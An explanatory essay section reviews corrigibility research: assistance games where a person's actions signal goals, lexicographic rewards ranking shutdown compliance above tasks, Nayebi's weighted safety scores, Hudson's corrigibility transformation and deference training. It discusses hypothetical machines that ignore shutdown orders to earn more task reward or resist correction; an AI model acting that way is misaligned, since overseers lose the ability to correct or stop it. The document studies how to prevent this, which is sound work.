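In an assistance game, a person can choose her actions partly to inform the machine, as the woman did when she made one paperclip and one staple. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses such informative actions to help people correct a robot that starts with a strong belief in the wrong goal.

In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places the third, and the robot places the fourth. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Only the person knows which shape she wants, and the robot starts 80 per cent sure that it is B.

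An ordinary robot assumes that she places her block as she would if working alone. If she wants A, she puts it at the side. If she wants B, she is equally likely to put it at the side or on top. Putting her block at the side therefore doubles the odds of A, raising its probability from 20 to 33 per cent. The robot still thinks B more likely and puts its own block on top. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, which also makes B. A person who wants A therefore cannot stop the robot from building B. The same thing happens whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure that she wants B.

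Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot expects her to think about how an ordinary robot would interpret her move. A person who wanted B would put her block on top, to make the robot less likely to misunderstand her. So if she puts the block at the side, she must want A. If she is perfectly rational, one block is enough to make the robot certain, whatever it believed beforehand. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in games where she loses nothing by signalling, the pair then do as well as if the robot had known her goal from the start.

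This still assumes a rational person, and it requires more of her than the off-switch game did because she must also reason correctly about the robot. The proof applies in the limit as her noise level approaches zero. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac exclude mistakes such as putting a block far away from the others, because a person with either goal would be very unlikely to make them. They expect that a robot that saw such a mistake would typically lose confidence and do nothing.

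In the block example, suppose each correct block is worth 1, each wrong one is worth −1, and she expects the ordinary robot to have a noise level of 1. A block at the side then changes the robot's mind only if it assumes her own noise level is below about 0.37. A systematic habit is worse. Suppose she wants B but always starts at the side, without thinking about what the robot will infer. The ordinary robot still builds B, but the robot that treats her move as a signal becomes certain that she wants A and is wrong every time.

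Milli and Dragan had already found this weakness. They prove that a robot does worse if it assumes a person is teaching when they aren't than if it takes a person literally when they are teaching. They also tested both kinds of robot on the routes that 60 people took across coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. The researchers told some of these people that a learner would study their route and earn points for them both. Even with this group, the literal robot inferred the rewards slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. About 30 per cent of the group took routes that looked more like those of someone just trying to score points.

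Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot gives people more control over the outcome whether or not its model of them is accurate, because it responds more strongly to what they do, but they don't prove this. A person who knows the convention can steer the robot towards any goal, but one who doesn't will steer it by accident. Their proposal strengthens the original argument when people are already close to ideal. They also call a robot "corrigible" if a person can steer it towards her goal through her actions, and their game has no off switch.

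### Ranking shutdown above the task

Because a faulty machine can explain away an order to stop, Carey wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even if the rest of the machine is badly wrong. The machine would also need some incentive to keep the module and none to avoid or remove it. His hard-wired button didn't achieve this.

One way to supply this incentive is to reward the machine for obeying a shutdown instruction, but Benavoli and colleagues explain why an ordinary reward is not enough. If obeying earns 10 points and each task is worth up to 1, a machine with 11 tasks left could earn more by ignoring the instruction. Enough tasks can outweigh any finite reward, and an infinite reward would make the machine unable to tell a good task from a bad one. Benavoli and colleagues therefore have the machine compare its options first by whether they comply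 with the instruction, and use the value of the task only to break ties.

The assistance game still runs on the lower level, where the machine learns a person's preferences and decides whether to ask her. Benavoli and colleagues assume that her errors affect only this level, because an instruction to shut down is simple enough for anyone to understand. An over-cautious traveller may understand the instruction and still give it for a bad reason, but the machine obeys her either way. The greater difficulty is that a machine which knows about her bias may book the flight before she has given any instruction. The higher level replaces the original argument for obeying an order to stop, but the decision whether to ask still depends on that argument, with all its weaknesses. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build this ranking of levels into a real system.

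In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, also ranks asking for approval above doing the task. He gives a machine separate scores for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task, in that order of priority. The weights on these scores are far enough apart that a machine can't make up for a failure on a higher-priority score by doing well on lower-priority ones.

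Suppose a task is worth between −3 and 3. In the most lenient case, weights of 15, 9, 8, 7 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The first score, which has a weight of 15, is +1 if the machine waits for approval and −1 if it acts or switches itself off without asking, so waiting earns 30 points more than either. By not waiting, the machine could gain at most 16 + 7 + 6 = 29 points on truthfulness, caution and the task combined, so it always waits.

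The machine waits for the person's answer however she errs. It waits for the traveller who refuses every trip worth less than 1.5, although she would do better on average if it didn't, and it would also wait for the toddler in the car. Nayebi replaces the original argument, which depended on human rationality, with one that doesn't require the person's answer to be informative. The machine therefore waits even when the answer is useless.

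Human error then affects whether the person benefits. Nayebi proves that a machine can accept every correction and still do harm, or resist correction and still do good. He guarantees that the person's average benefit is at least zero only if she stops every action she should expect to be worse than shutdown, and if shutdown itself isn't harmful on average. An over-cautious person meets the first condition even if she also stops good actions, but an over-permissive person doesn't meet it. In the original game, the over-cautious person could lose her veto. Here she keeps it and the guarantee covers her, while an over-permissive person keeps her veto but doesn't use it when she should. Nayebi suggests that the task score could come from an ordinary system trained on people's ratings, so their biases may also influence what the machine proposes.

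The guarantee also weakens if the machine has to learn its scores. With the weights above, Nayebi's bound puts the chance of a failure below 1 per cent only if the machine's total score is accurate to within about 0.001 in every possible situation, not just on average, on a scale where the best score is 26. Wider gaps between the weights increase the safety margin, but they also magnify any error in the scores that carry the larger weights.

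His theorem for many rounds is even harder to apply, because it requires the smallest safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. Here γ is the discount factor for the next round, and in the example the sum counts the task's weight three times. The margin is always less than a quarter of that sum, so the theorem covers only machines with γ below 1/9, for which the next round counts less than a ninth as much as the current one. A machine that plans ahead might still defer, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

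Other proposals also avoid relying on the machine's uncertainty about what people want. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when people should use their limited capacity for oversight, without trying to learn their reward function. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) turns almost any goal into one that accepts changes. The machine predicts how much reward each action would earn if it could prevent changes to its goal without losing any reward, and at each step it takes the action with the highest prediction. It gains nothing by actually preventing a change, because the prediction already assumes that it has. Hudson reports that this worked in small grid worlds and with language models that received the new goal in a prompt.

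*The Veto Variable* describes another way to keep the machine open to correction, which it attributes to Christiano. Developers could reward deference during training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown until deference becomes a stable habit. Neither Hudson's method nor Christiano's requires the machine to know which of a person's corrections are mistakes, so the machine accepts a biased person's mistaken corrections along with the good ones.
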